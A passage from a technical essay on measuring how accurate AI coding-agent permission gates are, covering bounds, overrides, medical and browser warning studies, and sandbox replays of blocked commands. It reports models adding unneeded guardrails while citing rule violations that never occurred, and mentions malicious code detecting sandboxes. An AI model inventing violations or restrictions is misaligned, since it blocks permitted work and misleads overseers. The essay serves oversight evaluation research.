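$$\max_j\,[m(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)] \;\le\; m(x) \;\le\; \min_j\,[m(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)].$$

The limits can't go below 0 or above 1. The harm rates $m(x_j)$ come from executed actions, so the method still assumes that blocked and executed actions are equally dangerous wherever both exist.

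For example, suppose a gate sometimes allows the deletion of folders with up to 10 users but always blocks the deletion of folders with more. Among folders with 10 users, 20% of deletions cause harm. If each additional user can change the harm rate by at most 2 percentage points, the rate for folders with 15 users is between 10% and 30%. For folders with 50 users, the range is 0% to 100%.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander tested the method on 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page, where Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random. They removed some of the data to simulate a policy that never showed less promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They used the remaining 10,086 visits to estimate the click rate under policies that would show those articles to more people. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, depending on the policy. With $L = 1$, the bounds were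 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case range, and narrowest where the fewest points lacked overlap. Extrapolating from a fitted model overestimated the click rate. With larger values of $L$, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomised data.

The results depend on $L$, and the data can only rule out values that are too small. In a second test, on a dataset for classifying yeast proteins, the observed outcomes changed too quickly for $L = 1$, so with large samples the method gave no valid bounds. With $L = 4$ and 10,000 observations, the bounds contained the true value in 98% of runs, allowing an error of 0.01. But a value that fits the data may still be too small, because outcomes may change faster where nobody has observed them. Khan, Saveski and Ugander therefore recommend working out how large $L$ can be before a conclusion fails, and then judging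 whether an $L$ that large is plausible.

The harm from agent actions often won't change smoothly at the boundary of an absolute rule, because people tend to put such rules where they expect harm to jump. Anthropic points out that the same push of code can be routine or a leak depending on where it lands, so two nearly identical commands can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Extrapolating from allowed actions to blocked ones works better for features like the number of people using a folder than for categories like public and private.

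Tamano's method uses earlier information instead. Suppose a gate always blocks uploads once an agent has opened a confidential file. Ten minutes earlier, the sessions that led to blocked uploads may have looked like those that led to allowed ones. Tamano calculates weights from that earlier point, where overlap can still exist. The method requires the harm model's error to be the same for all later situations that share the same earlier one. In this example, the model would have to be equally wrong about uploads with and without the confidential file, which is hard to defend when the file is the reason for the block.

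### Asking about a slightly more lenient gate

An evaluator can also ask a different question, one that doesn't depend on the always-blocked actions. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, studies what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment changed by the same factor $\delta$. For a gate, if $\pi(x)$ is the current chance that an action runs, the new chance is

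$$q(x) = \frac{\delta\,\pi(x)}{\delta\,\pi(x) + 1 - \pi(x)}.$$

With $\delta = 1.5$, a 25% chance becomes 33% and a 1% chance becomes 1.5%. A chance of zero stays at zero, so the calculation doesn't require the outcome of any action that couldn't have run. Kennedy compares such shifts to judges becoming slightly more lenient.

In the earlier two-type case, the gate let 800 of 900 downloads and 40 of 100 deletions run, and 1% of the executed downloads and 25% of the executed deletions caused harm. Multiplying the odds of execution by 1.5 would let about 31 more downloads and 10 more deletions run, causing roughly 0.3 and 2.5 more harms. About 7% of the newly allowed actions would therefore be harmful. This estimate would not change if there were also 50 uploads and the gate blocked all of them. The estimate still assumes that blocked and executed actions of the same type are equally dangerous.

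The approach is more useful for whole sessions, where the gate makes many decisions. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) note in *Incremental causal effects* that positivity is more likely to fail when treatment happens at several points in time. Even a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip at ten points would have 1,024 possible treatment sequences. Kennedy calculates that such a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing any of them.

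Kennedy describes these effects as more descriptive than prescriptive, which limits their use here. A company usually can't set its gate to multiply the odds of execution. It can remove a deny rule, but that would raise the chance of execution from zero, a change this method doesn't cover.

### Reporting less and changing less

The simplest response is to report only what the data support. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe trimming, which drops cases whose chance of treatment, $e$, is too close to 0 or 1, and overlap weights, which weight each case by $e(1-e)$. These weights are largest when $e$ is 0.5 and fall to zero at 0 and 1. In the invented example, overlap weights give a harm rate of 15% among the disputed actions, close to the 16% of disputed blocks that were justified.

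Both methods change which actions the estimate covers. A company that published the 16% as its gate's block precision would understate it by almost half, since the true figure is 30%. It should report that 16% of 450 disputed blocks were justified and that it has no estimate for the other 450.

A company may still want to know whether it can safely relax a rule. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for a pretrial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment gives an arrested person points for factors such as a current violent offence or a pending charge, and flags a risk of new violent crime at 4 points or more. Everyone with the same points gets the same result, so there is no overlap. The data covered 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomly determined whether the judge saw the assessment. The judge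 saw it in 948 cases.

The method bounds the effect of recommendations that the existing rule never made, using a limit on how fast effects can change with the number of points. It then chooses the rule with the best worst-case result. Since the data already show how the existing rule performs, the method keeps that rule unless an alternative does better even in the worst case.

The method's choice of threshold depends on how much worse a violent crime is than a flag. If it is less than 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, which flags 95% fewer people. Otherwise, the threshold stays at 4. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited how fast effects can change to three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates and used an 80% confidence level, so the guarantee is weaker than the word "safe" might suggest. The data were too noisy to justify changing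 the assessment's recommendation on cash bail.

A gate operator could apply the same logic. If one harm is again as bad as 100 needless blocks, the operator should allow a kind of action only if its worst-case harm rate is below about 1%. For folders with 15 users, the worst case was 30%, so the company should keep blocking their deletion. But suppose deleting folders with 10 users caused harm only 0.2% of the time, and each additional user could add at most 0.1 percentage points. The worst case at 15 users would then be 0.7%, and the company could allow those deletions if it trusted the limit. When harm is very serious and the limit is loose, an operator using this method will nearly always keep the rule.

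### Outages, rule changes and sessions without a gate

Always-blocked actions sometimes run by accident. If a gate lets everything through when its server fails, we can see what some of them do during an outage. Claude Code denies actions when the server fails, so its outages don't provide this evidence. Even with a gate that lets everything through, an outage covering 1,000 actions in the invented example would include only about 5 that every approver blocks. If 2 of those caused harm, the 95% interval for the harm rate would run from about 5% to 85%.

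An evaluator can estimate the harm a new rule prevents by using outcomes from before the rule, when the actions it blocks could still run. But companies often add a rule just after an accident, so the weeks before the rule may contain more harm than usual. Suppose 1 in 10 deletions of shared folders causes harm on average, and a company bans them after 3 of the last 10 caused harm. An evaluator who used those 10 deletions would overestimate the harm the ban prevents by a factor of three.

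Sessions without a gate are far more common. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. An evaluator with access to those sessions could run the auto mode classifier on their recorded actions and investigate the effects of the ones it would block. As with actions near a cutoff, it would be best to use only the first such action in each session. This method doesn't work for actions blocked by deny rules, which also apply in bypass mode.

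The harm rate from bypass sessions may not apply to other sessions, because users choose the mode. Some probably choose it when little can go wrong, such as when the agent works on a disposable copy of a project. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review production changes themselves will also do their most dangerous work in other modes. Other users turn to bypass mode out of frustration with permission prompts. Anthropic says this fatigue was pushing engineers at its customer Gusto towards it, and the engineers who see the most prompts may well be running the riskiest commands. These reasons bias the harm rate in opposite directions, and Anthropic hasn't published how common each one is.

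The bias could be large. Suppose three-quarters of the always-blocked actions in bypass sessions happen in disposable environments, where they do no harm, and the rest are as dangerous as those in the invented example. The harm rate in bypass sessions would then be 11% instead of 44%. Applying that rate to the 450 always-blocked actions would give about 50 harmful ones instead of 198, and overall block precision would seem to be 14% instead of 30%. If the log recorded which environments were disposable, the evaluator could leave those sessions out and get the right answer.

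Comparing the same users over time would remove some of these differences. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier. An evaluator could run the classifier on the commands that users ran before they switched to auto mode. However, their tasks might have changed after the switch, since Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents working alone for hours.

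## User overrides as a source of outcome labels

Bypass mode removes the gate for a whole session, while an override lets a single action run after the gate has blocked it or warned against it. The log can then include an outcome for an action that the gate stopped. But users choose which blocks to override, usually for reasons related to danger.

### From a denial to a label

In Codex, a user who disagrees with a denial can enter `/approve` to open a list of up to 10 recent denials from the current thread. According to OpenAI, selecting one approves that exact action for one retry in the same context. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

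A blocked action therefore gets a label only if the user sees the denial ($V = 1$), overrides it ($O = 1$), and the retry runs ($A = 1$). For blocked actions with recorded features $x$, the chance of this is

$$P(V=1 \mid x)\; P(O=1 \mid x, V=1)\; P(A=1 \mid x, V=1, O=1).$$

Any of these three probabilities can also depend on how dangerous the action is, for reasons missing from the log.

Users see fewer denials when they leave agents to work alone. Anthropic describes a customer, Nuro, whose research agents run overnight and return finished code changes in the morning. Nobody is there to respond to a denial during the night, and by morning the agent may have found another way to do the task. Overrides therefore come mostly from attended sessions, which may involve different work from unattended ones.

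Among the users who do see a denial, some override it because they have information the gate didn't have, and others because they want to get on with their work. The second review then removes some of the overrides, probably including many of the most dangerous ones.

Finally, harm is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. A user who has just overruled the gate may watch the result closely, but may also be reluctant to report damage from an action they approved.

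The retry can also have a different outcome than the original action would have had. If the user makes a backup before approving a deletion, the deletion may do no harm, although it would have destroyed the only copy when the gate blocked it. The label then records the outcome of the retry, not the original action's $Y^*$.

### A hundred overrides in the invented example

Suppose users override 100 of the 900 blocks in the invented example. All 100 retries run, nobody takes extra precautions, and 4 of the actions cause harm.

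| | Blocked actions | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Not overridden (hidden) | 800 | 266 | 33% |
| Total (hidden) | 900 | 270 | 30% |

An evaluator who applied the 4% to all 900 blocks would estimate 36 harmful actions instead of 270. The 95% confidence interval for the 4% runs from about 1% to 10%, well below the true precision of 30%. The users in this example were good at recognising false alarms. They overrode 15% of the harmless blocks (96 of 630) but only 1.5% of the harmful ones (4 of 270), though the log doesn't show these percentages.

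If we assume nothing about why users overrode some blocks and not others, the remaining 800 blocked actions could all be harmless or all be harmful. Block precision is then between 4/900, or 0.4%, and 804/900, or 89%. The 100 labels narrow the range from 0% to 100% by 11 percentage points, which is the share of blocks that users overrode.

Overrides are more useful when combined with the comparison between approvers, which put block precision between 8% and 58%. The upper figure assumes that all 150 of the lenient approver's blocks stopped something harmful. If 16 of those blocks were among the harmless overrides, each batch contained at most 218 harmful actions instead of 234, and precision is at most 53%. This holds whatever the users' reasons were, as long as the 16 actions did no harm.

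### Informed and habituated users

The 4% is too low because the users were well informed. Other users would give a different figure for the same 900 blocks:

| How users choose what to override | Harmful among 100 overrides | Apparent block precision |
|---|---|---|
| They recognise most false alarms | 4 | 4% |
| They override out of habit, whatever the action | About 30 | About 30% |
| They override when urgent production work is held up | 45 | 45% |

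When users override blocks out of habit, the actions they let through are close to a random sample of blocked actions, so the outcomes are representative. But a habitual override isn't evidence that a particular block was wrong, and the company suffers about 30 harms instead of 4. Users under pressure may override blocks on unusually risky work, which makes the gate look more precise than it is.

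An observed harm rate of 4% could therefore come from careful users overruling a fairly precise gate or from careless users overruling a very imprecise one. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs evidence about how users decide whether to override.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. These are responses to requests, not overrides of blocks. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject it for reasons unrelated to safety. Most permission prompts are probably for safe commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

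Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of habit, since every command it tested was clearly dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode would have blocked. If users overrode blocks as readily, their overrides would be almost useless for identifying which blocks were wrong. But the testers never saw a block, whereas a user who has to open a list of denials and pick one at least knows that the gate blocked the action.

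### What people do with browser warnings

Web browsers offer much larger samples of overrides. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing in mid-2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics, and covered only warnings that users could bypass. The share of warnings that users clicked through varied widely:

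| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct. SSL warnings can signal an attack, but badly configured servers also trigger them. People therefore overrode warnings more often where false alarms were more common, as informed users would.

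Other results look more like the effect of habit. Among Chrome users who saw an SSL warning, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the page did so within 3.5 seconds. Users also clicked through the most common type of SSL error faster and more often than the others. The data cover 16.7 million SSL warnings in Chrome but don't show which were false or what happened to people who continued, so we can't tell how many of the warnings were justified.

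Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they encountered real warnings. Users obeyed or ignored warnings for many reasons that depended on the context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. An evaluator should therefore expect both informed and careless overrides, in proportions that differ between kinds of action.

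Requiring more steps to override a block may not make users think harder about it. Chrome users had to click twice to bypass a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users bypassed it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide when they see the warning, and that additional clicks rarely change their minds. The comparison is only suggestive because the browsers differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that Codex's `/approve` command filters out careless overrides.

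How long software remembers an override also affects the count. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warnings. Chrome warned on every visit, so it would record nine overrides in ten warnings, or 90%. Firefox remembered the exception by default, so it would record one in two, or 50%. A field experiment in *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) found substantial differences between six policies for remembering such decisions. In Codex, each override allows only one retry, so a user who repeatedly needs the same harmless action could contribute many labels. Evaluators should count distinct actions as well as overrides.

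Chrome gave users no way to bypass 20% of its SSL warnings, compared with 1% for Firefox. The protected sites included Google and PayPal, where an attack could do a lot of damage. In coding agents, overrides likewise provide no outcomes for actions that a gate never lets users approve.

### Following patients after medication alerts

Hospitals have better data on what happens after an override. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn about the dose, an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can usually override the alert. Researchers can then judge from the patient's records whether the override was appropriate, and look for an adverse drug event (an injury caused by the medication).

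*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Only 5 of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug events, so in most of this literature "appropriate" is an expert's opinion of the decision, not an observed outcome.

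One of the five is *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (2018), by Wong, Rehr and colleagues. It covers 1,525 high-dose alerts in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Doctors overrode 1,418 of them, or 93%. Two reviewers judged each override against criteria set in advance. Reviewers who didn't know those judgments then assessed whether the patient had suffered an adverse event.

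| Reviewers' judgment of the override | Overrides | Patient received the drug | Adverse events | Events per 100 times the drug was given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1,259 | 791 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Inappropriate | 159 | 20 | 1 | 5.0 |

Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but 13% of the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the doctors themselves may have caught the remaining inappropriate overrides. Codex's second review could similarly catch inappropriate overrides, so those with observed outcomes would be safer than the full set users requested.

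Inappropriate overrides appear about four times as likely to end in harm as appropriate ones, but that figure depends on a single event among the inappropriate overrides. Wong and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.001), yet Fisher's exact test on the counts in their table gives p ≈ 0.24. The study is stronger evidence that a good decision can still end in harm, since 10 of the 11 events followed overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate.

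Even a 93% override rate leaves the precision of the alerts uncertain. Patients received the drug after 811 of the 1,525 alerts, and 11 of those cases involved an adverse event. The other 714 alerts have no observed outcome for giving the drug. If we count an alert as justified when giving the drug as ordered would have caused an adverse event, between 0.7% and 48% of the alerts were justified.

Doctors' precautions also make the outcomes harder to interpret. When doctors gave a reason for overriding a high-dose alert, the most common was "Will monitor". A doctor who watches the patient closely can reduce the dose at the first sign of a problem, so the observed harm may be lower than it would have been without the alert.

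### Why an override is not a verdict

People can override a warning while agreeing with it. Doctors in Wong and colleagues' study gave a reason for 325 overrides. They chose "Will monitor" 177 times and "Benefit outweighs risk" 101 times, but "Inaccurate warning" only 3 times. A user who lets an agent restart a production server during an outage may likewise accept the gate's assessment but decide waiting would be worse.

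Even an explicit complaint about a warning can be mistaken. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined 26,501 overrides in intensive care. Doctors had marked 268 of the alerts (1%) as inaccurate. Reviewers assessed 93 of these and agreed with the doctor's decision in 61 (66%). Agreement was 83% for allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely, but zero for the 15 alerts about drug interactions. The study didn't look for harm, so the reviewers may have been too strict about interactions that intensive care staff could manage. Still, an evaluator who accepted every complaint would have counted all 15 interaction alerts as errors.

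A user's acceptance of a block is also weak evidence that the block was justified. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. According to the log, physicians had overridden 200 of them and heeded 182. Of the overridden alerts, 7.0% were clinically relevant, compared with 7.7% of the heeded ones, so the logged response was almost unrelated to whether an alert was relevant. This result may not apply to a gate that stops the action, because the alerts appeared beside the order and required no response. Park and colleagues had also chosen alert types that physicians often overrode.

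The log was also wrong about many of the responses. After reading the patients' records, Park and colleagues counted 355 of the 382 alerts as overridden, because physicians had often cancelled an order after an alert and entered it again within 48 hours. Similarly, a developer can accept a denial and then run the command in another window. The agent's log would show an unchallenged block, although the action ran.

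In the invented example, an evaluator who counted the 100 overridden blocks as mistakes and the other 800 as justified would calculate a precision of 89%, when the true figure is 30%. The blocked action was harmless in 96 of the 100 overridden cases, but also in 534 of the other 800. Users may not have overridden those 534 blocks because they never saw the denial, or because the agent found another way to finish the task. OpenAI's benchmark of user-approved requests has a related weakness.

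A single harmless outcome after an override doesn't show that the gate was wrong to block the action, since blocking can be sensible even if only one in five similar actions would do harm. We can estimate that share from the outcomes of many similar overrides.

### What to record when a user overrides

The log should link the original denial, the override and the retry, and show whether the retry passed the second review and whether it ran. It should also keep denials that nobody overrode, and record whether and when the user saw them. Otherwise, the evaluator can't distinguish users who accepted a block from users who hadn't seen it. If the company can observe commands that users run themselves, it should match them to earlier denied actions with the same effect.

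The override screen should ask separately whether the block rested on a factual error and whether the user is accepting a risk. In the "cancel my job" case, the user might answer that the cluster job is theirs. That fact explains both the override and the harmless outcome, and an evaluator can look up job ownership for the blocks that nobody overrode. An answer like "I need this done now" explains the override but is not evidence that the action was safe. Doctors in the high-dose study left an optional reason field blank for 77% of their overrides, so a short list of reasons with room for a comment would probably work better.

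The time between the denial and the override helps to identify habitual approvals, as does the number of prompts the user has already answered in the session. Neither measure is conclusive, because an expert may recognise a false alarm in a second. The company should also save the state of the affected files or systems at the denial and again at the retry, so that an evaluator can see whether the user made a backup or changed anything else in between.

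Someone other than the user should check the outcome, ideally for every override, since there will be few of them. The check should follow a fixed schedule and not wait for a complaint.

A company can also remove one of the selections by randomizing how prominently it shows the override option. Among denials that policy allows users to overrule, it displays the option prominently for a random half and leaves it in a menu for the rest, so the two groups of blocked actions are equally dangerous on average. Suppose each group contains 400 denials, and users override 60 in the first group with 6 harms and 20 in the second with 1 harm. The prominent option then led to 40 more overrides and 5 more harms, so about 12% of the additional actions were harmful. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few harms, and it covers only blocks that users override when the option is easy to find.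 It also assumes that the display affects harm only by changing which blocked actions run.

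## Computing a blocked action's effect from the tool's rules

The effects of some blocked agent actions are easier to predict than whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, which nobody can calculate. A command that deletes a folder removes the same files every time it runs on the same disk in the same state, so an evaluator with a copy of that disk can run the blocked command on the copy and see what it would have done.

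This method doesn't rely on similar actions that ran, so it doesn't need positivity and can provide outcomes for actions that every approver blocks, including those covered by a deny rule.

Let $s$ be the state of the system when the gate blocked the action, and $a$ the command. If the tool follows fixed rules $f$, then

$$s' = f(s, a), \qquad Y^* = h(s, s', c).$$

The effect of an action is the difference between the old state $s$ and the new state $s'$. Whether that effect counts as harm, $h$, also depends on the context $c$, such as who needed the files that the action would delete. Running the action on a copy of $s$ gives $s'$, but the evaluator still has to find out $c$.

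An evaluator needs more than the command to work out its effect. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what this deletes. In one workspace the command deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. An evaluator whose log contains the command but not the Makefile can't tell the two cases apart.

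### Dry runs, rollbacks and copies

The simplest method is a dry run, an option in some tools that lists the changes a command would make without making them. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would remove. The evaluator has to trust that the list is complete, and many scripts written for a single project have no dry-run option.

For a database, the evaluator can use a transaction, a group of changes that become permanent only after a final commit. They open a transaction, run the blocked statement, count the rows it changed or deleted, and roll the transaction back. Doing this on a restored copy is safer, because an open transaction can lock rows that other users need and a rollback can't undo everything. In MySQL, for example, dropping a table commits the transaction automatically, so a rollback would not restore the table.

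A more general method is to run the command on an isolated copy of the whole working environment. Caper, the gate from Wu and colleagues, does something similar before every decision. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works, and then runs the command in that container with networking off. It records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. In tests, the sandbox added about 0.5 seconds per allowed command and 1.5 seconds per blocked one.

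A company that kept Caper's reports would know what each blocked command did inside the container. It would lack data on far fewer effects than a company whose gate only inspects the command.

Other recent systems also delay an action's lasting effects. *Tether* (2026) runs each command in an isolated Linux environment and holds its network requests until a policy decides whether to forward or drop them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes all of a task's file changes in a shadow copy and queues outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. Both systems are meant to prevent harm, but an evaluator could use the changes and messages they discard as a record of what the blocked actions would have done.

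A company could also let a reversible action run on the live system and then undo it. *POLAR* cites a definition from automated planning research, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. But restoring the state doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If an agent deletes a web page and the company restores it ten minutes later, anyone who visited in between saw an error.

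### Simulated tools

Without a copy, an evaluator can use a language model to predict what the tool would do. ToolEmu (2023), an early example, emulated tools this way to look for risky agent behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that the emulated effect is the model's prediction of what the call does, not the result of running the code. Newer safeguards use world models, which predict how an action will change the agent's environment. Systems like Caper instead run the real code in a sandbox.

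Wu and colleagues compared predicted and observed effects on their 102 dangerous tasks and their safe twins. When the approver received effects that a model had predicted from the command and the files it referred to, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, the same share as when it received no effects. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. On the dangerous tasks, predicted effects reduced harm from 17.6% to 3.9%, while observed effects reduced it to 7.8%.

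Predictions might therefore help a cautious gate, but they are a poor source of labels. Suppose an evaluator has 180 harmless blocked actions and labels an action harmful whenever the approver would block it. At the rates above, the evaluator would mislabel about 111 of them using predicted effects and about 2 using observed effects.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models' predictions against recorded agent sessions. A model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, because most actions were safe. Predictions also got substantially worse several actions ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, warns that a simulator can diverge from the real environment during a long simulation, and that a safeguard relying on it may then reject a correct action.

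### What to save when the gate blocks

The gate should save the system's state before it returns the denial, because the agent may change the same files in its next step. The following items would cover most commands:

| What to save | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact command, working folder, user account and permissions | The same command can succeed for one account and fail for another |
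| All files the command could reach, including scripts it calls | The effect may depend on a file that the command doesn't name |
| Versions of the tools and the operating system | A later version may behave differently |
| The database's position in its own log of changes | The evaluator can restore the database to that moment |
| The time, environment settings and running processes | Some programs depend on them |
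| What the agent read earlier, and what it produced from it | A harmless-looking message may contain a secret |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the last row with an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for a Slack channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, and an evaluator who replays only the last one may not realise that the message draws on the secret. In 45 risky workflows, versions of existing defences stopped 14 violations before they took effect, while Cordon, which tracks these connections between steps, stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues chose the workflows and built the versions of the other defences, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

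A copy can be very accurate if the evaluator has the original starting point. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, started 708 copies of software-repair sessions from stored container images and re-ran the agent's earlier commands in each. All but one of the 11,702 commands gave the same return code as in the original session. But a return code mainly shows whether a command succeeded, so matching codes don't prove that the files were identical. The sessions also ran in self-contained containers, which are much easier to copy than a production system with users and other services.

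Rebuilding the state later from an ordinary log is harder. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Trace2Eval* with real coding sessions whose logs held each tool's output but no full snapshots. Their system restored the files that appeared in the log and filled the gaps by inference or from public sources. The acceptance rate for the rebuilt workspaces was 82.6%. The system also re-ran the original tool calls, and a model rated how well the new results matched the old ones, averaging 0.92 out of 1.

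That may be good enough for a benchmark, but it could easily fail for a blocked deletion. If the agent never opened the files it tried to delete, their contents won't be in the log. A model could fill this gap with plausible files, but the evaluator wants to know what the real files contained.

### From effect to harm

In the earlier database example, an engineer blocked 260 requests to delete databases. Replaying them would show that every request deletes a database, but only 94 of the deletions would have caused harm. An evaluator who counted every deletion as harm would calculate a block precision of 100% instead of 36%. An inventory of backups would help, but only half of the deletions without a backup would have caused harm, because the company might no longer need some of the data.

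Wu and colleagues describe a database migration command that would also have dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it would lose data and there was no backup. This is a sensible reason to block, but a migration can also shrink a database by removing unused tables, and the report doesn't show whether anyone needed these three.

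The block preserves some of the missing evidence. Because the files still exist, the evaluator can check whether anyone opened them in the following months, ignoring automatic backups and virus scans. If a colleague relied on a file and had no other copy, deleting it would have done harm. If nobody opened it, deleting it would probably have been harmless, although somebody might still need the file next year.

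The evaluator also has to measure the effect directly, not by whether the agent's task succeeded. Ahad and colleagues studied 78 pairs of a model and a decision, such as sending a payment. They restored the history up to the decision, had the model choose its next action again, ran that action, and compared its immediate effect with the original action's. They then replayed the original later actions and final answer and ran the usual check for task success. They repeated this five times for each pair and used the majority result.

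Of the 78 pairs, 51 passed the task check, but in 23 of those the immediate effect had changed. In 22 of the 23, the model still called the intended tool, so comparing tool names would also have missed the change. The experiment re-ran decisions that models had already made, not blocked actions, and a changed effect isn't necessarily harmful. But it shows that an evaluator can't conclude that a blocked action was harmless just from replaying it and seeing the task succeed.

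When the rules define harm completely, a program can decide whether a safeguard was needed. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates such a case with a simple board game. Language models read records of games and chose which guards to add to the software around a game-playing agent. One guard blocked an illegal special move, and a deterministic program (the oracle) checked whether that move had ever occurred.

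| Games shown to the models | Runs in which they added the guard |
|---|---|
| Some contained the illegal move | 60 of 60 |
| All legal, no noticeable pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, but some happened to repeat a square | 15 of 60 |

In the 15 unwarranted cases, the models cited violations that hadn't happened. One of the five models produced 11 of these cases, so the rate may not apply to other models. Adding a sentence saying the list of rules was complete eliminated all 15, as did removing the suggestion that the games contained failures. A company that asks a model to grade replayed actions should therefore avoid instructions that assume the blocks were justified.

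The unnecessary guard had no effect on legal games, so a score based on observed failures was perfect with or without it. In a second experiment, the models could add guards over four rounds, and the system kept any addition that didn't lower the score. By the end, 11 of 60 runs had acquired the guard. No run acquired it when the models had to cite a violation that the oracle could confirm.

A company could require each deny rule to have stopped at least one action that a replay confirms as harmful. This would expose rules that block only harmless actions, but it would be wrong for rules against rare disasters, which are worth having before the first attempt. A company also has no automatic way to recognize most kinds of harm. A program can check whether a command changed a file outside the project, but not whether the change mattered to anyone.

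### What a replay can't compute

A replay can show that an agent would have emailed a customer list to a supplier, but not whether the supplier would have deleted the list or passed it on. The evaluator can count the disclosure itself as harm, but if harm depends on what the supplier does with the list, the outcome is still missing.

Responses from outside services are missing too. *ShellVis* (2026) describes a tool that shows programmers what a shell script does while they write it. The tool accurately simulates changes to files. For actions on other computers, the paper suggests that the user could type in the expected response so that the script can continue. The rest of the simulation then depends on the user's guess. If a script uploads files and deletes the local copies after a successful upload, a replay that assumes success will show the deletion even if the real upload would have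 failed.

This problem affects some gates more than others. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex mainly reviews requests to go outside the sandbox, such as requests for network access, so a company may be able to replay few of the reviewer's denials. Auto mode also reviews shell commands that affect only local files, and those commands are easier to replay.

Programs can behave differently on a copy of the system. Wu and colleagues note that a command's effects may depend on the time, chance or its surroundings, and that malicious code may detect a sandbox and wait to act until it is outside. A replay that shows no damage is therefore weaker evidence that an action was harmless if the action was blocked as a suspected attack.

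People and other agents keep changing the live system after an action is blocked. Suppose a blocked command would have taken an hour to clear a shared folder, and a colleague saved a report there halfway through. A snapshot from the time of the block wouldn't contain the report, so the replay would miss its loss. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called a stale write, in which one agent overwrites newer data because it is working from an old version. The evaluator could detect some of these conflicts by comparing the replayed changes with what others did to the same files during that hour.

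Replaying one action doesn't show what the agent would have done next. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method for debugging groups of agents. The method replays a recorded session up to a chosen step, changes that step, and then runs the models and tools live, which may do something different from the recording.

Gonuguntla measured how much the rest of a session can change by copying recorded sessions 30% and 70% of the way through and continuing each copy with either the original model or a different one. When a different model took over at the 30% point, its first action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of cases. Even with the original model, the first action differed in 6% of cases for one model and 35% for the other. By the end of the session, 53% of the first model's copies and 96% of the second's had departed from the recording.

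The experiment changed the model, not a gate's decision, so these percentages don't apply directly to blocks. But even unchanged copies departed from the recording, so one replay with the action allowed can't establish how the session would have ended.

To estimate the single-block contrast, an evaluator could copy the session 20 times at the moment of the block, allow the action in 10 of the copies, and compare the average harm between the two groups at the end. This works only if the copies include everything the agent might use later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that we can always restore an agent's context by cutting its transcript, but can restore the outside world only partly.

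### Replays in the invented example

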